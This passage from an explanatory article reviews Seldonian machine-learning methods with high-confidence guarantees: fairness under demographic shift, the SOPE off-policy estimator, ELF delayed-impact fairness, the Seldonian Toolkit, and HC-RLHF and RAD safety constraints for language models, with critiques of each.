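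The KL conversion may be another cause. Demographic parity limits the difference between men's and women's positive rates to 0.1. If both rates are exactly 50%, a KL limit of 0.182 on each group lets either rate move between about 21% and 79%. The algorithm bounds the two rates separately, so it must allow for a difference of 0.58. To pass, a model would have to give nearly everyone the same prediction, with positive rates for both sexes below about 0.7% or above about 99.3%. If the program applied the limit as the dissertation describes, more data would not solve the problem. Using the factor of 1.2 directly would give a much tighter bound, though rates of 50% could still move between 40% and 60%.

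### What the user must know

Both methods assume that the population will change by no more than a limit the user sets, rather than not at all. If the change exceeds that limit, the guarantee no longer holds. Giguere considers having to choose a KL limit a serious restriction, especially for people without training in statistics. He suggests developing bounds for more intuitive measures, such as the earth mover's distance, which reflects how far data values have moved and would suit a case where every measurement drifts slightly upward.

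Ranges for group shares are easier to choose, because censuses and past applications provide evidence. They may be hard to check later, because the method doesn't assume that anyone records the demographic attribute once the model is in use. The method also treats the training proportions as known, although users often have to estimate them from the same data. Giguere proposes searching over ranges for both the old and the new proportions, which would remove this assumption but make the test more cautious.

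### Later research on fairness under shift

In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) studied the similar question of whether a model that is fair on one distribution stays fair on an unknown one within a set distance of the first. They derived a bound on how much its fairness can change.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines fairness itself as stability when group proportions change. Suppose a model approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B. If A's share of the population rises by 10 percentage points, the overall approval rate rises by 1 point. The ratio of the two changes, 0.1, equals the gap between the groups' approval rates. A model with a small gap is therefore stable under any change in proportions, and Taturyan and colleagues obtain guarantees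 for a range of proportions without knowing which one will occur. Giguere's method can also cover a range, but it accepts any safety definition a user can write in his interface.

Another Seldonian method protects against a change in how people use a model's output. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) covers representations, which are condensed versions of data that other models take as input. Its condition has the same form as Giguere's, but g measures the largest demographic parity gap that any later model could produce from the representation, so the user doesn't need to know the later task in advance.

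Other studies drop the assumption that nothing changes within a group. Loan applicants from one group might become more likely to default after a local factory closes, even if the group's share of applicants stays the same. Giguere's weights can't correct for this. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) addresses such changes in outcome rates by adjusting a model's outputs to the new population. This adjustment requires access to people's sensitive attributes.

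A change in the population can make a model much less fair, depending on the definition of fairness. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested methods that train a model to hide group membership in its internal representation. When the groups' outcome rates changed, the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions, grew from 0.02 to 0.19. Methods that hid group membership separately among people with the same outcome kept the gap in error rates stable (0.05 before the change and 0.03 after), but their demographic parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32. Equal error rates do not produce equal rates of positive predictions when one group has more positive outcomes, so a user who expects such a change has to choose which to keep equal.

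## What did he work on at UT Austin, and how have his collaborators continued?

At Austin, Giguere published the demographic shift paper and worked on off-policy evaluation, estimating how well a new decision rule would perform from data collected under a different one. Niekum's publication list also includes a 2021 robotics paper that Giguere co-wrote, on estimating how the parts of jointed objects can move.

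### Judging a new rule from old data

The 2021 paper by Yuan and colleagues, with Giguere as third of five authors, deals with using existing records to estimate how well an untested rule would work. Trying out such a rule to dose hospital patients or control a robot could hurt someone.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call a decision rule a policy. Each record is a history of up to L steps, and each step has a state S (the situation), an action A and a reward R. The value of a policy π is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step:

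J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ Rₜ ].

The task is to estimate J for a new policy πₑ from m histories collected under an old policy π_b. Trajectory importance sampling does this with the same kind of weights as Giguere's demographic shift method, but applies them to actions instead of groups. At each step, the ratio

ρₜ = πₑ(Aₜ | Sₜ) / π_b(Aₜ | Sₜ)

compares how likely the two policies were to take the recorded action. The weight of a history is the product of its ratios, and the estimate is the average of the weighted total rewards. This estimate is unbiased as long as the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take.

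The problem comes from multiplying the ratios. Suppose there are two actions, the old policy picks between them at random, and the new policy always picks the first. The ratio at each step is 2 if the old policy chose the first action and 0 if it chose the second. Over ten steps, only about one history in 1,024 matches the new policy, and that history gets a weight of 1,024 while all the others get zero. With 1,000 histories, there is a 38% chance that none matches, in which case the estimate is zero however good the new policy is. Over 20 steps, the weight of a matching history exceeds a million. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, which helps with early rewards but not with late ones.

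A newer alternative ignores how a policy reached a state. Let d(s, a) be the discounted share of steps that a policy spends in state s taking action a. The method weights each reward by

w(s, a) = dₑ(s, a) / d_b(s, a),

a single ratio, however long the history. But nobody has observed how often the new policy would visit each state, so the analyst has to estimate w, often by fitting a neural network. A model that is too simple can't represent the true ratios, and the fitting procedure for a flexible one may settle on a poor solution. Either problem can bias the estimate, and more data may not remove the bias.

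### Joining the two methods

Yuan and colleagues illustrate their solution with two rooms joined by a door. Two policies may take different routes through the first room, but both must pass through the door. What happens afterwards depends only on the state and action at that point, so the analyst can use a visit ratio for reaching the door and action ratios for everything after it.

Their estimator, SOPEₙ (Spectrum of Off-Policy Estimators), makes this switch n steps before each reward. The weight on reward Rₜ is

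ŵ(Sₜ₋ₙ, Aₜ₋ₙ) · ρₜ₋ₙ₊₁ ⋯ ρₜ if t > n,

ρ₁ ⋯ ρₜ if t ≤ n,

where ŵ is the estimated visit ratio. SOPEₙ adds up the weighted, discounted rewards in each history and averages the totals over the m histories. Setting n = 0 recovers the visit-based method, and n = L recovers per-decision importance sampling. In the two-action example, n = 3 keeps the product of action ratios from exceeding 8.

The main experiments used two small simulated environments, where the researchers could compare each estimate with the new policy's true value. In Graph, an agent moves for 20 steps along two parallel chains of states, gaining a point on one and losing a point on the other. The old policy chose the first action 50% of the time and the new policy chose it 90% of the time, so the full-history weight has a variance of about 20,000. In Toy Mountain Car, an agent moves along a row of 21 positions and loses a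 point per step until it reaches the right end. The old policy chose the first action 60% of the time and the new policy chose it 50% of the time. Even with policies this similar, the variance of the weight reaches about 58 over 100 steps.

In both environments, mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) formed a U shape as n increased, because bias fell while variance rose. Some intermediate estimators had lower error than those at either end. An intermediate estimator also had the lowest error in the standard Mountain Car environment, though that test used only ten trials. The advantage depended on how much the policies differed. The estimator at the visit-based end was sometimes best when the policies were extremely different, as was the one at the trajectory end when they were nearly the same.

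A user would still have to choose n without knowing the true value. Yuan and colleagues leave a method for choosing n automatically to future work.

SOPE improves estimates but doesn't give a safety guarantee by itself, because it supplies no high-confidence bound. UMass Amherst still lists the paper among those "related to creating Seldonian RL algorithms". Such an algorithm could naturally use SOPE in candidate selection, where errors can't break the guarantee. In the safety test, an error in ŵ would shift the bound by an unknown amount. The paper suggests that high-confidence methods may be more appropriate for uses such as medicine.

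### Guarantees about long-term effects

Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, put off-policy evaluation inside a safety test. Giguere is not an author, though Brun, Thomas and da Silva are. Their algorithm, ELF, addresses the problem that a model can satisfy a fairness rule on the day it makes its predictions and still harm people later. A bank might care, for example, about applicants' savings rates two years after its decision. If I is such a later outcome, with higher values better, the safety definition is

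g(θ) = τ − E[ I | c ].

The condition c picks out a group, and τ could be that group's average outcome under the old model.

The held-out records contain outcomes that followed the old model's predictions, so ELF reweights them by how much more or less likely the new model is to make the same prediction. If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant 20% of the time and the new one would approve 60%, each recorded approval counts three times and each refusal counts half. Each person receives only one prediction, so the ratios don't multiply as they do over a long series of decisions. But a bank that always refused a certain kind of applicant has no evidence of how a loan would affect those applicants.

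The experiment used records of young people in US foster care. The models predicted who would have a full-time job after leaving the program. The average later outcome had to be at least as good as under the old model for both White and Black youth, with δ = 0.1 for each group. ELF never returned an unfair model in 500 trials. Models from Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints, an earlier quasi-Seldonian algorithm and ordinary logistic regression failed to satisfy both requirements. With 1,000 records, ELF's models were 83% accurate, while the others were over 90% accurate. With 4,096 records, ELF returned a model 91% of the time.

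However, the later outcomes were artificial. In the main experiment, each was 0.9 times the model's prediction (1 for a job, 0 for none) plus 0.1 times a random number whose distribution depended on race. The model could therefore affect a group's average outcome only by changing the share of that group it predicted would find work. To pass, a model essentially had to predict employment for each race at least as often as the old model did, which the competing methods weren't designed to do. The experiment supports the mathematics but provides little evidence about real long-term effects.

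ELF also assumes that the world doesn't change between data collection and use. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding assumption when outcomes take years to appear.

### The Seldonian Toolkit

Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit*, turned the basic algorithm into software that engineers can install. Giguere is not an author of this paper either, but it cites his demographic shift work as a possible extension. The toolkit has three parts:

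- A graphical interface lets users build safety definitions by dragging and dropping blocks, or start from five ready-made fairness definitions.
- The Engine, a Python library, runs candidate selection and the safety test. It works with models from common libraries such as scikit-learn and PyTorch.
- The Experiments Library plots accuracy, how often the algorithm returns a model, and how often returned models violate the definition on new data, each against the amount of data.

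The paper's example predicts house prices from artificial data and requires similar accuracy in two zip codes. Ordinary linear regression always violated this requirement, while the toolkit's models never did. However, the toolkit's models were less accurate, and the Engine needed about 1,000 data points before it could return a model.

The toolkit doesn't resolve how to specify harms that users can recognize but can't easily put into a formula. Hoag and colleagues give the example of a chess robot that broke a child's finger. When the toolkit uses the t-test, as in a credit-risk tutorial from Seldonian ML, its guarantee is only approximate.

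### Language models

Niekum returned to UMass Amherst in September 2022, and he and Thomas have since applied the approach to language models. Developers often tune these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score responses the way people would, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. An existing variant, Safe RLHF, trains a separate cost model on comparisons of which response is more harmful and limits the average cost, but it does not guarantee that the finished model meets the limit.

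Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a safety test. Giguere is not an author. In their algorithm, HC-RLHF, the safety definition is

g(θ) = E[ C(x, y) ] − τ,

where C is the cost model's score for response y to prompt x, and τ is the limit. What stands in for harm is therefore the average score from a learned model. Candidate selection maximizes reward while keeping the average cost plus an inflated safety margin below τ. The candidate then answers held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives the upper bound. No off-policy weighting is necessary, because the new model can produce its own responses without anyone acting on them.

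The experiments used three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In 30 trials with the smallest model, with δ = 0.1 and τ = 0, every candidate passed the test and none was unsafe, so the test never had to reject an unsafe one. This result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, just under the 10% that δ allows. In a second experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers tried five limits from 0 to −12, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

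GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses on 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. It rated HC-RLHF's more harmless in 46% and Safe RLHF's in 29%. The rest were ties.

The guarantee is only as meaningful as the cost model. HC-RLHF trains the cost model by fitting

Pr( y₁ is more harmful than y₂ ) = σ( C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂) ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two scores matters here, so adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. The comparisons therefore don't determine which score separates harmful from harmless, and a limit of τ = 0 has no fixed meaning. Safe RLHF uses extra training terms that push harmful responses' scores up and harmless ones' down, but HC-RLHF leaves them out.

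The printed algorithm also omits τ from the safety test, apparently by mistake. The omission makes no difference when τ = 0, but with τ = −9, a model with an average cost of −5 could pass even though g would be 4.

A model can also meet a limit on average cost while causing rare, serious harm. If 99 responses each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which is within a limit of zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this weakness "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. The guarantee also assumes that prompts in use resemble those in the test, and this assumption fails if users learn to rephrase harmful requests. Chittepu and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

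In *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (2025), also written without Giguere, Tse, Thomas and Niekum seek a guarantee about performance instead of harm. Their algorithm, POSTPI, combines policy optimization with a safety test for settings where the true reward is unknown.

### Limiting the worst responses

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replaced the limit on average cost with a condition on the whole distribution of costs. Niekum is the senior author, and neither Giguere nor Thomas took part. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of a model's responses do not exceed, so that Q(0.95) marks the start of the worst 5%. Their method, RAD, compares the new model with a reference model and requires

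∫ v(q) · max( 0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q) ) dq ≥ κ.

The integral runs from 0 to 1 and adds up the improvements over the reference. The weights v(q) let the user emphasize the worst responses.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with seven choices of weights. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 55% for the reference model. As a check that didn't depend on the cost model, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to compare RAD's responses with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

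| RAD's weights | Safe responses | HarmBench: RAD less harmful | HarmBench: Safe RLHF less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| One point in the distribution (VaR) | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| Only the worst responses (CVaR) | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| Rising linearly | 94% | 34% | 29% |
| Rising as a power | 96% | 30% | 21% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28% | 20% |
| Wang distortion | 96% | 25% | 26% |

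Five of the seven versions gave safe responses more often than Safe RLHF, and five did better on HarmBench. The HarmBench margins were small, and many of the percentages varied by several points across the three training runs.

RAD's condition doesn't guarantee better worst-case behavior, because it counts improvements but ignores deteriorations. With equal weights and κ = 10, a model could meet the condition by lowering costs by 20 points for the least harmful 60% of the distribution, even if its worst responses became worse. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chosen risk measure improves by at least κ only when there are no such deteriorations, and report that these typically shrink toward zero during training. RAD also has no failure tolerance and no safety test on held-out data, so it isn't a Seldonian algorithm. To make it one, its designers would need a high-confidence bound on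 the cost of the worst responses.
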